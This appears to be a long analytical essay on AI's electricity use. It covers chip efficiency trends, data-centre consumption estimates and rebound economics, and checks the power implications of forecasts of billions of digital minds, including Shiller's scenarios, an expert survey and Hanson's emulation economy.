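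In 2016 Sandberg still used the faster rate when he corrected Krauss's doubling time, although Krauss's three years was closer to the truth for the period since 2000. Sandberg also noted that the world's computing capacity had grown about as fast as efficiency, so the two trends cancelled out.

The slowdown came from a limit on how far engineers could lower the voltage. The energy needed to switch a transistor depends on its size and on the square of the voltage. For decades engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, and both changes saved energy. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Chip designers have since looked for savings elsewhere, including in AI accelerators, which drop much of the circuitry of a general-purpose processor and fill the space with simple units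 that all do the same kind of low-precision arithmetic.

Even so, AI chips have not clearly outpaced Koomey's law. Estimates of their efficiency gains run from 29% to 40% a year, and the lower end is slightly below the rate for computers in general since 2000. The gains come in steps, when a new generation goes on sale. A Blackwell processor at Colossus 2 does the work of about 2.5 H100 chips and draws 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for an H100. It therefore does 1.5 to 1.8 times as much work per joule, a gain of 21% to 32% a year over the roughly two years between the two chips.

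Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, entered volume production in 2026. Sharma gives it a peak of about 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, which is lower than his figure of 4 × 10^13 for Blackwell, because Rubin draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. But his Blackwell figure looks about double what it should be. If a Blackwell processor matches 2.5 H100s, it does about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Halving the precision doubles that. Chipmakers also usually assume that a chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, which doubles it again, to 2 × 10^16 a second, or 2 × 10^13 per joule at 1 kilowatt. Rubin would then be 10% to 40% better per joule. Its memory bandwidth has improved more, from 8 to about 22 terabytes a second, which is 20% to 50% more per watt. This matters for agents because they spend much of their energy fetching text they have already processed.

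### How fast the chips accumulate

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026)). If chips become 40% more efficient each year, the power needed to run each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5/1.4). If they become 29% more efficient each year, it grows about 1.9-fold.

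| | Computing | Computing per joule | Power or electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2010 to 2018 | up 26% a year | up 25% a year | up less than 1% a year |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | up 150% a year | up 29% to 40% a year | up 80% to 95% a year |

Efficiency is improving slightly faster in the second row than in the first. Efficiency would have to double every nine months to hold power flat while computing grows 2.5-fold a year.

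These growth rates are for sales. Most AI chips stay in use for several years, so total power would keep rising for some time even if sales stopped growing.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its chip counts on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of the counts could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum power each can draw.

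Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google sold or took delivery of chips rated at about 0.31 gigawatts in total in the third quarter of 2023, and 0.85 gigawatts a year later, 2.7 times as much. The chips' total computing power rose only 2.6-fold, so the average new chip became slightly less efficient. One reason was the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia sold in China to comply with American export rules. It has 15% of an H100's computing power but draws 57% as much electricity. Excluding the H20, efficiency improved by about 6%. The 40% figure averages flat periods like this one with the jumps that follow when buyers move to a new generation of chips.

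Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an Inference Performance Index, which is a better measure of how many agents the chips can run than computing capacity alone because it also takes account of memory and the links between chips. The 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity comes from this index. Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so if computing capacity per watt rose by 40%, the power needed to run all the chips nearly doubled, while the energy needed for a given piece of agent work fell by 60%.

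### Electricity use in all data centres

The world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% to 155 TWh, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That implies they used about 103 TWh in 2024 and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total growth. Electricity use at all other data centres grew by about 6%.

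A 50% rise in electricity use is well below the 80% to 95% annual growth in the power of new chips. Operators may run new chips further below their maximum power, and AI-focused sites contain other equipment whose electricity use grows more slowly. One of the two estimates may also be wrong. A delay between buying chips and switching them on can't explain the gap, because sales grew even faster in the years before.

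Estimates of the total differ even for past years. Our World in Data compares the IEA's figure for 2025 with S&P Global's, which is 788 TWh. Cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, accounts for half to two-thirds of the difference. The two series are much closer on growth, with the IEA's rising by 12% a year since 2020 and S&P's by 14%.

In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity, an average of 108 gigawatts. This includes about 465 TWh for AI-focused sites, three times their 2025 figure. That implies growth of 25% a year, half the 50% rate of 2025. If the 2025 rate continued, AI-focused sites alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030. If their electricity use grew 1.8-fold a year, the same rate as the power of new chips, they would use 2,900 TWh, or about 9% of the electricity the world now generates.

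The IEA expects slower growth mainly because gas turbines, grid connections and high-bandwidth memory are in short supply. It expects the memory, a component of AI chips, to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Companies can also no longer fund all data-centre investment themselves, so the pace depends on lenders and investors. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make a much faster rise before 2030 less likely, but it sees room for higher growth afterwards.

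Ostrovsky calculates that, on present trends, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Running at 60% of capacity on average, they would use about 525 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects for AI-focused sites in the whole world. For all American data centres in 2030, Mytton quotes an IEA forecast of 426 TWh and a range of 383 to 793 TWh from the research institute EPRI, based on announced construction projects. He doubts the high end because he expects the incentive to save money to keep energy use lower.

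The best-known early forecast for AI turned out too low. In October 2023 Alex de Vries, a data scientist at the Dutch central bank, estimated that Nvidia would be shipping 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, and that a year's shipments running at full capacity would use at least 85.4 TWh a year, excluding cooling (Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*). The 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used in 2025 comes to about 119 TWh without overhead, at a PUE of 1.3. Another IEA estimate, that servers with accelerators used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024, gives 62 TWh for 2024 and about 93 TWh for 2025 if it also grew by half. By either estimate, AI passed 85 TWh about two years before 2027.

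The comparison is a little unfair to de Vries, since his figure covered one year's shipments, not all the servers in use. His 85.4 TWh is equivalent to 9.7 gigawatts of new servers a year. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold chips rated at about 0.66 gigawatts in total, probably enough for a little over 1 gigawatt of servers, or 4 to 5 gigawatts a year. If that rate grew 1.8-fold a year, Nvidia reached de Vries's figure around the start of 2026, still a year or more ahead of his projection.

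De Vries's estimate for a single use of AI, by contrast, was too high. He calculated that if each of Google's nine billion daily searches became a chatbot conversation, Google would need as much electricity as Ireland. In 2025, Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for its median Gemini prompt. At that rate, nine billion prompts a day would use 0.8 TWh a year, a few percent of Ireland's consumption. The IEA estimates that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text would take under 4 TWh.

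### When a saving raises energy use

De Vries had anticipated that objection, arguing that efficiency makes people want more of whatever a technology produces, so it saves no energy in the end. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal in 1865, noting that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of it. Whether this happens with computing depends on how much demand grows as prices fall.

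Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon). If ε is 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 2%. Suppose that electricity is the only cost of computing. The price is then proportional to 1/η, where η is the number of operations per joule, and the quantity of computing that people buy is proportional to η^ε. Energy use is that quantity divided by η:

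E ∝ η^ε / η = η^(ε−1)

Energy use rises with efficiency only if ε is greater than 1. If efficiency doubles and ε is 0.5, energy use falls by 29%. It would fall by 50% if people bought no extra computing, so the rebound effect cancels part of the saving. If ε is 1, energy use doesn't change. If ε is 1.5, the same doubling raises energy use by 41%.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. If its share is s, a 1% gain in efficiency cuts the price by only about s%. With a price elasticity of demand ε, people then buy sε% more computing, and energy use changes by (sε − 1)%. At Colossus 2, electricity is about 11% of the combined annual cost of equipment and electricity. Even with an elasticity of 2, energy use would scale as efficiency to the power of 0.22 − 1, or −0.78, so doubling the chips' efficiency would cut it by about 42%. Energy use would rise only if ε were above 9. Tripling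 the price of electricity would raise its share to 27%, but ε would still have to be above 3.7. People almost never respond that strongly to the price of anything, so lower electricity bills are unlikely to explain AI's growth.

Other improvements lower the price much more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. A lower chip price doesn't reduce the electricity each computation uses, so any extra computing that people buy in response raises energy use. Better software reduces chip time and electricity in the same proportion. If a program needs half as many operations for a task, the whole cost of the task falls by half, and energy use rises if ε is above 1.

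| What improves | What happens to the cost of a task | Energy use rises if ε is above |
|---|---|---|
| Chips use less electricity but cost the same | Only the electricity part falls | 9 |
| Software needs fewer operations | The whole cost falls in proportion | 1 |
| Chips get cheaper but no more efficient | Only the hardware part falls | 0 |
| Chips improve by 49% a year in price and 40% in efficiency | Falls by about 32% a year | 0.86 |

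The last row is the most realistic for hardware, and its threshold is low. If demand rises slightly less than proportionally as prices fall, the two trends together leave energy use about where it was. The table also overstates the fall in cost, because servers, buildings and power equipment have not become cheaper as quickly as chips. Correcting for this would raise the last threshold.

Nobody seems to have measured ε for AI computing. Mytton writes only that cheaper AI will raise total use if demand is elastic. The table's last row allows a rough test. If lower prices alone had made sales grow 2.5-fold a year while costs fell by 32%, ε would be about 2.3, which is high but not absurd. Most of the growth in that case would come from cheaper hardware rather than saved electricity.

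AI could also cause a broader rebound across the economy, because people it makes richer would spend some of their extra income on things that use energy, such as travel and larger homes. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. At present levels of energy use, that is 6 to 24 exajoules a year, or roughly two to seven times the electricity that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

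### When a site's power is fixed

The formula assumes that companies can buy as much electricity as they want at a given price. Many can't, because they already use all the power their grid connection or turbines can deliver. When such a company installs more efficient chips, it does more computing with the same amount of electricity, whatever the value of ε, as long as customers will pay for the extra computing. After five years of improvement at 40% a year, a site limited to one gigawatt would do 5.4 times as much computing.

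An owner in this position has a strong reason to want efficient chips even though electricity is cheap, because each megawatt earns more than ten times what its electricity costs. Chips that are 40% more efficient let the owner sell 40% more computing from the same power connection, and the extra sales are worth several times the whole electricity bill.

Training works in a similar way, because developers tend to set a budget and build the largest model it allows. Koomey and Masanet note that AI researchers have often used efficiency gains to build bigger models. According to Epoch AI, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the power they draw has grown 2.2-fold a year. More efficient chips account for part of the difference and longer runs account for the rest, since a run that takes twice as long needs half the power for the same computation.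 If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, the runs must have become 30% to 60% longer each year.

A shortage of computing also weakens the link between efficiency and price, because sellers can charge what customers will pay, however little the electricity costs. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push up the price of the most capable models, especially for agents with long contexts, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Chip owners would then keep most of the savings from better chips as profit or spend them on more hardware.

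If turbines, transformers and grid connections limit the whole industry, and not only single sites, the world's AI power will grow as fast as suppliers can deliver that equipment. Efficiency would then determine how much thinking that power can support, and a better chip would leave total energy use unchanged.

### Rebound, new uses or an investment race

Koomey and Masanet reject the claim that today's growth is an example of Jevons's paradox. In their view, demand for AI is rising faster than efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, as it would even without the efficiency gains.

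The timing supports them. Computers had been getting more efficient for decades before the AI boom, and in the 2010s this kept electricity use flat. Efficiency gains did not suddenly speed up in 2023, but sales of AI computing grew about sixfold that year. Nvidia and Google provide stronger evidence. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, the computing power they added each quarter grew 2.6-fold even though new chips were no more efficient. Performance per dollar was also nearly flat until the middle of 2024, so lower hardware costs can't have caused that growth.

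Software did become more efficient, though, which leaves more room for rebound than Koomey and Masanet allow. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year. Yet AI's electricity use rose by half in 2025, which would take 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The main AI companies reported about three times as many active users as a year earlier, so the rest of the increase must come from each person doing more tasks or more energy-intensive ones.

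Heavier tasks probably account for most of it. Video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. If one in a hundred chatbot prompts using 0.24 watt-hours each is replaced by an agent request using 50, the average energy per request triples. Some of this is rebound in a loose sense, because few people would have paid for an agent at 2023 prices. But 2023 models could not have done the work at any price. Agents spread because models became both good enough and cheap enough, and a single elasticity can't separate the effects of capability and price.

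The companies are also buying chips in advance of demand, based partly on what they expect to sell in a few years. The largest technology firms spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025, and the IEA expects a further 75% rise in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Each of them would rather build too much than leave the market to a rival. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

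The main AI companies' sales grew about fivefold in a year, which suggests that the race has real customers behind it. But chips bought on expectations could quickly stop selling if those expectations changed. If investors cut their spending so that computing grew by only 30% or 40% a year, efficiency gains at the present rate would hold power use roughly level, as they did in the 2010s.

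## Forecasts of billions of digital minds by 2050

Some of the AI chips that companies are buying may run digital minds, which are systems with goals, personalities and lasting relationships. In late 2025, Shiller estimated how many of these there will be between 2030 and 2050. One method adds up the possible uses for digital minds and gives about 1.3 billion of them in 2050 in the median case. The other projects the world's total computing capacity and calculates how many minds a small share of it could run. Shiller concludes that a lack of computing is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds, but does not convert the projected capacities into electricity. At the efficiency of 2025 chips, those capacities would draw between 40 gigawatts and 1,200 terawatts.

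### Adding up the uses

Shiller considers 16 kinds of digital mind. Some are social, such as virtual friends, tutors, pets and nannies. Others are workers, such as assistants, employees, researchers and robot labourers. The rest, such as game characters and "simulants" (simulated people who inhabit virtual worlds), have something closer to lives of their own.

For each kind, Shiller simulates many possible futures, drawing random values for the uncertain quantities. These include the year a good product appears, the number of people who might want one, the speed of adoption and the share of products mind-like enough to count. In half the simulations, no convincing robot pet ever appears, and in the rest one appears between about 2028 and 2032. Shiller counts between 5% and 25% of the world's pet owners as possible customers. Of these, 0.25% to 2% buy a robot pet at first, and ownership levels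 off at 10% to 30%.

| Year | Sum of the medians | Sum of the means | Sum of the 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The medians add up to 1.3 billion, which probably understates the typical total, because a kind of mind with a 40% chance of becoming common adds nothing to that sum. Virtual employees, for example, are absent from more than half of the simulated futures, so their median for 2050 is zero, although their mean is 1.26 billion. The sum of the high estimates is too high, because all 16 kinds would have to boom at once to reach it. Means can be added without this problem, so 12 billion is the average total across the simulated futures, though a few futures with enormous populations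 pull it up.

In the median case, most of the minds are friends, secretaries and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many people want them. Employees, researchers and simulants account for most of the mean, because their numbers have no such limit and they run for much longer. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week and an employee to work around the clock. A virtual researcher would do ten years of thinking in each calendar year, so it would need ten times the computation of one that thinks at human speed.

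If all 1.3 billion minds were virtual friends, on average about 48 million would be running at any moment. At the 69 watts per chat session that Luo and colleagues measured on a busy server, they would draw 3.3 gigawatts, about as much as two sites the size of Colossus 2. If each friend needed a full brain-equivalent, at one kilowatt, they would draw 48 gigawatts. The 12 billion minds of the mean case, running continuously, would draw about 840 gigawatts at 69 watts each. At one kilowatt each, they would draw 12 terawatts, three and a half times the world's electricity use.

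### Five futures for the world's chips

The capacity method starts from Nvidia's announcement that it had sold more than 3.5 million Blackwell processors. Shiller takes these to be 75% of Nvidia's output and Nvidia to supply 80% of the world's AI computing, and concludes that the world makes the equivalent of about five million Blackwells a year. Their combined speed is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10^15 per chip. A Blackwell draws about one kilowatt, so the implied efficiency is 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. (The stated percentages actually give 5.8 million chips, which would raise every power figure based on this efficiency by 17%.)

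Shiller then describes five scenarios that differ in how much more computing a dollar will buy and how much companies will spend. Each scenario's capacity includes old chips, which stay in use for five to eight years. Dividing that capacity by the 2025 efficiency gives the power the chips alone would draw.

| Scenario | Computing per dollar, against 2025 | Yearly spending on chips | Capacity in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Chip power at 2025 efficiency | Efficiency gain needed to fit within 1 TW |
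|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | same | $0.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 40 GW | none |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | $0.3 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 0.8 TW | none |
| Moderate | 16 times | $1 trillion | 3.3 × 10^25 | 12.5 TW | 12.5-fold |
| Rather optimistic | 64 times | $2.5 trillion | 4.0 × 10^26 | 150 TW | 150-fold |
| Highly optimistic | 512 times | $5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1,200 TW | 1,200-fold |

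With 2025 chips, the moderate scenario would need nearly four times the world's electricity, and the highly optimistic one would need 60 times the world's primary energy. Neither is feasible without more efficient chips. The required gains look manageable when spread over 25 years. To keep power demand within a terawatt, efficiency would have to improve by 11% a year in the moderate scenario, 22% in the rather optimistic one and 33% in the highly optimistic one.

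Shiller cites a 40% annual improvement in efficiency. Over 25 years, that compounds to a 4,500-fold gain, which would cut power demand to about 270 gigawatts in the highly optimistic scenario and less than 3 in the moderate one. At 29% a year, the low end of recent estimates, the gain would be only about 580-fold, and the highly optimistic scenario would require 2 terawatts. These figures hold only if every chip in use is new. If chips from six successive years each supplied a sixth of the computing and efficiency improved by 40% a year, they would draw 2.7 times as much power as new chips alone.

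A 4,500-fold gain is probably impossible with present transistor technology. By Shiller's list of chip speeds, a Blackwell chip does 4.5 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. The estimated CMOS ceiling of 3 × 10^14 is only 67 times higher, and chips improving by 40% a year would reach it in about 12 years. With a 67-fold gain, the moderate scenario would need 190 gigawatts, the rather optimistic one 2.3 terawatts, and the highly optimistic one 18 terawatts. Using 4-bit numbers throughout would bring the highly optimistic scenario down to about 4 terawatts. If the ceiling were also five times higher, which is within the uncertainty of the estimate, that scenario might just fit within a terawatt. Shiller notes that the forecast's 512-fold improvement is well below the theoretical limits of other kinds of hardware. No one yet makes any of these at scale.

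Shiller's price assumptions also point to a smaller efficiency gain. Smaller transistors and better designs make chips both cheaper and more efficient per operation, so it would be odd if computing per dollar rose 16-fold and then stopped while efficiency rose 4,500-fold. If efficiency instead improves as much as computing per dollar, a dollar buys the same wattage of chips as in 2025, and power use rises in proportion to spending. The chips would then draw 190 gigawatts in the rather conservative scenario, 780 gigawatts in the moderate one and about 2.4 terawatts in each of the two optimistic ones. Chips use about 40% of an AI site's power, so whole sites would draw about 2 terawatts in the moderate scenario and 6 terawatts in each optimistic one.

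The speed of construction would be just as hard to manage. The five million chips of 2025 cost roughly $100 billion, or $20,000 per kilowatt. At that price, $5 trillion a year would buy 250 gigawatts of chips. The world's electricity output has never grown by more than about 1,500 TWh in a year, or an average of 170 gigawatts.

### How many minds a small share could run

Digital minds would get only part of this capacity. Shiller considers shares from 0.001% to 10%, finds 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible, and acknowledges that the range isn't based on any firm principle. Estimating the number of minds also requires an estimate of how much computation each one needs. The table shows what 0.01% of the moderate scenario's 2050 capacity could run. That share is 3.25 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which would draw 1.25 gigawatts on 2025 chips.

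| Yardstick for one mind | FLOP/s per mind | Number of minds | Power per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10^15 | 3.3 million | 385 W |
| Only the parts of the brain that thinking needs | 10^14 | 33 million | 38 W |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights, 100 tokens a second | 8 × 10^13 | 40 million | 31 W |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights, 100 tokens a second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 billion | 0.5 W |

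Shiller gives 8 × 10^14 for Llama 3, but the stated rule of two operations per weight per token gives a tenth of that.

Only the smallest yardstick produces billions of minds, and its 0.5 watts per mind is far too little to run one because it assumes that chips always work at their peak speed. Luo and colleagues measured 69 watts per session, which scales to about 24 watts for a model of this size and speed. At that power, 2.3 billion such minds running at once would need about 55 gigawatts. If they were active only six hours a week, as Shiller expects of virtual friends, the average would be 2 gigawatts.

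Power would therefore not prevent people from having billions of artificial companions. Shiller's conclusion holds for the median case but is weaker for the large populations that dominate the mean. Twelve billion minds, each using a brain-equivalent of compute around the clock, would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. That is 37% of the moderate scenario's capacity, nearly four times the largest share that Shiller considers.

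### The cap at 1% of the world's electricity

Shiller makes one calculation of how much computing a given supply of electricity allows. One percent of the 30,000 TWh that the world generates each year is an average of 34 gigawatts, enough to run about 49 million 700-watt chips. Without better efficiency, these chips could do at most about 10^23 FLOP/s. Four of the five scenarios pass this level by 2030.

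Shiller recognises that the 1% limit is arbitrary. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1% of the world's electricity would cost about $60 billion a year, less than companies already spend on the chips. AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and would pass 1% in 2027 if their use kept growing by 50% a year. But the calculation covers only the chips' electricity use, and adding the rest of each site would more than halve the cap.

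Shiller thinks suppliers could power 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP/s even without much better chips, and that power need not be a major limit below that. On 2025 chips, 10^24 FLOP/s would take about 385 gigawatts, or 11% of the world's electricity. The moderate scenario passes that level soon after 2030 and reaches 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 2035. That would take 2.9 terawatts on 2025 chips, but about 100 gigawatts if efficiency improved by 40% a year, or 225 gigawatts if it improved by 29% a year. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to together draw an average of 108 gigawatts in 2030, so even the moderate scenario needs rapid efficiency gains well before 2050.

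### Half of the world's work

The power demand of a large population of digital minds can also be estimated from the work it would do. About 3.5 billion people have jobs. If AI agents did half of their work, they would complete 1.75 billion workdays every day. At 10 million tokens per workday, they would process 1.75 × 10^16 tokens a day. That is 175 to 1,750 times the world's total in mid-2025, which *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts at 10^13 to 10^14 tokens a day. At 1 joule per token, the agents would draw about 200 gigawatts, or 6% of the world's electricity, if they worked every day of the year.

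The 2026 model that the 10 million tokens come from gives a much higher figure because it derives energy from prices. Its central assumptions are 12 million tokens per workday and a price of $1.40 per million tokens. In the model, the provider spends 60% of that revenue on running the service and 12% of the running cost on electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. About 10 cents of the price of each million tokens therefore goes to electricity, which buys 1.7 kilowatt-hours, or 6 joules per token. At 15 million tokens per workday, doing half of the world's work would take an estimated 11,000 TWh a year, an average of about 1.25 terawatts.

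These results are very sensitive to the inputs. The first version assumed that a workday took 140 million tokens at $5 per million, or $700, and the revision lowered this to 10 million tokens at about $1 per million, or $10. The model treats electricity as proportional to spending, so the revision cut the estimated energy for a day's work 70-fold. Tokens per workday are still the largest source of uncertainty, and the model allows prices from 5 cents to $9 per million tokens, equivalent to about 0.2 to 39 joules per token. Prices are also a poor guide to energy, since a provider that cuts its prices to win customers uses as much electricity per token as before.

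Even in the revised model, electricity supply tightly limits rapid deployment. If the world added 1,000 TWh of annual generation each year for four years and gave all of it to AI, the agents would have 4,000 TWh a year. To do half of the world's work with that, they would have to cut their tokens per workday to about 5.5 million, with the model's other inputs at their central values.

Estimates that do not depend on token prices are lower. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks. The central figure for one developer's daily use of coding agents is 2,150 watt-hours, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900. If a day's work took that much energy, half of the world's work would take about 160 gigawatts, with a range of roughly 90 to 430.

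The 2,150 watt-hours is itself an estimate, so its agreement with 1 joule per token is only limited support for that figure. Two analysts multiplied the token counts in their own usage logs by energy figures derived from other estimates. No company discloses the energy needed to reread cached text, and one analyst used a range of 1% to 25% of the energy for new input. The other assumed 7 joules per written token, 1.4 per new input token and 0.14 per cached token. Those figures average 0.23 joules per token for the mix of tokens in the records of the engineer that Vartziotis and colleagues studied. That average would cut the 200 gigawatts to about 46.

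*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the energy AI models used on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning factory schedules. Another AI model compared each result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On average, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download, used 0.43 megajoules per task and saved 1.64 hours of expert time. Failed attempts counted towards the energy but not the time saved. At that rate, saving eight hours takes 2.1 megajoules, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, saved 2.8 times as much time per joule but less time in total.

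The time saved per joule fell by 65% when Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI, because those experts worked faster and produced better results. The comparison also leaves out the time people would spend checking the work, and the AI judge agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 test cases.

| Basis of the estimate | Energy per eight-hour workday | Power for half the world's work |
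|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 against experts working alone | 0.6 kWh | 43 GW |
| GLM 5.2 against experts using AI | 1.7 kWh | 120 GW |
| Coding agents, central estimate from Bahi | 2.2 kWh | 160 GW |
| 10 million tokens at 1 joule each | 2.8 kWh | 200 GW |
| Price-based model, 15 million tokens | 25 kWh | 1.25 TW |

The GLM 5.2 rows leave out cooling and power conversion, and the price-based row is based on about 250 working days a year, while the others are based on every day. On this evidence, agents that did half of the world's work would probably draw between 50 and 400 gigawatts if harder jobs took no more tokens than the coding, analysis and office tasks in these estimates, but harder jobs might take many more. Shiller's average of 1.26 billion virtual employees in 2050 would be an even larger workforce, because each would work three human workdays every 24 hours. At 10 megajoules per workday,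 they would draw about 440 gigawatts.

### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented. They defined digital minds more strictly than Shiller, counting only computer systems that are capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly the welfare capacity of a human, meaning the capacity to benefit or suffer harm in a way that matters morally.

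The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad then asked everyone to suppose that the first one was an AI system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for digital minds' total welfare capacity to match that of various numbers of humans. The table's two power columns, which are not from the survey, show what the minds would draw if each had one human's welfare capacity and used either 20 watts, like a brain, or one kilowatt, like a brain-equivalent on current hardware.

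| Humans matched | Median years | Mean years | Power at 20 W each | Power at 1 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 | 20 kW | 1 MW |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 | 20 MW | 1 GW |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 | 20 GW | 1 TW |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 | 20 TW | 1,000 TW |

The means exclude respondents who answered "never", and they are much higher than the medians because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. Power is no obstacle to running a million minds at either figure, but a trillion minds would need as much power as all the primary energy people now use, even if they were as efficient as the brain.

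Some respondents did take energy into account in their comments. One argument was that digital minds might be about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and would improve with time, so energy would become a bottleneck only once there were very many of them. Respondents also mentioned that AI might run into energy limits around 2030 on its current path, and that nuclear fusion might increase the supply by 2040. In their summary, Caviola and Saad list energy as one of more than a dozen possible constraints, alongside regulation, weak demand, shortage of capital and public opposition.

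The case for reaching a trillion quickly depended on computing. A trillion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each need 10^27 FLOP/s, and the comments suggested that the world might have that much "effective compute" when the first digital mind appears. The argument was that the computation used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year and better algorithms add another factor of three. But effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips, which helps only if the software lets a mind run on fewer than the assumed 10^15 operations per second. Training runs have also grown faster than the world's total computing capacity.

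In actual operations, 10^27 FLOP/s is about a third of the capacity in Shiller's highly optimistic scenario for 2050. It would take 385 terawatts on 2025 chips, or about 3.3 terawatts on chips at the efficiency limit of 16-bit CMOS, which is nearly all the electricity the world uses. A trillion minds within ten years would therefore require both an extraordinary expansion of the power supply and chips near that limit, unless the minds needed much less computation than a brain.

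Respondents also disagreed with Shiller about what most digital minds would do. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, only 10% of digital minds would be designed to converse with people, although about a third of respondents expected a majority to be. If most digital minds are workers rather than companions, they will run for far more of the day, so the same number of them will need more power.

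Welfare capacity could also grow faster than the number of minds, because a digital mind might have many more experiences per hour than a person. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much within ten years. Speeding up a mind would not save energy, because thinking 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 times as much computing each second and, on the same hardware, 1,000 times the power.

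## Robin Hanson's cities of emulated people

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives the most detailed account of a society of digital minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book uses standard economics, physics and engineering to describe a world in which emulated people, or "ems", do nearly all the work. The typical em thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, and so needs 1,000 times the computation of an em running at human speed. The ems live in a few hot, crowded cities of computers, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. Their energy use depends on how many copies are profitable to run, how fast they think and how much heat their hardware releases per operation.

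### What Hanson assumes

Hanson assumes that companies can emulate a brain cheaply, copy the emulation as easily as any other software, and run it at almost any speed. In his scenario, people can make a few small tweaks to an emulation, but nobody understands brains well enough to redesign one. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive, so employers will want emulated workers for some time.

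In this world the economy doubles every few weeks, and the era lasts a year or two. An emulation at the typical speed would experience the era as one or two thousand years. Hanson bases the growth rate partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass, and partly on history. He wrote in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that the world economy has more than once switched abruptly to growing over a hundred times faster.

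The emulations crowd together because they think so fast. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so a mind running 1,000 times faster reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light can make a 30-kilometre round trip in that time. Two such minds can therefore talk without a noticeable delay only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres, which is the limit Hanson gives.

Hanson expects billions of emulations, and perhaps trillions. A billion of them running at 1,000 times human speed would do as much thinking as a trillion at human speed. On hardware as efficient as the brain, either population would use 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity's current primary energy use. The larger populations he describes therefore require hardware far more efficient than a brain, which he expects emulations to have.

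### Why wages would fall to running costs

If running an emulation costs $5 an hour, including hardware, power and cooling, and its work sells for $20, anyone who rents more hardware and makes another copy gains $15 an hour. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the price of the work, and copying remains profitable until that price nears $5. Hanson estimates that once emulations of 1,000 different people compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of running costs.

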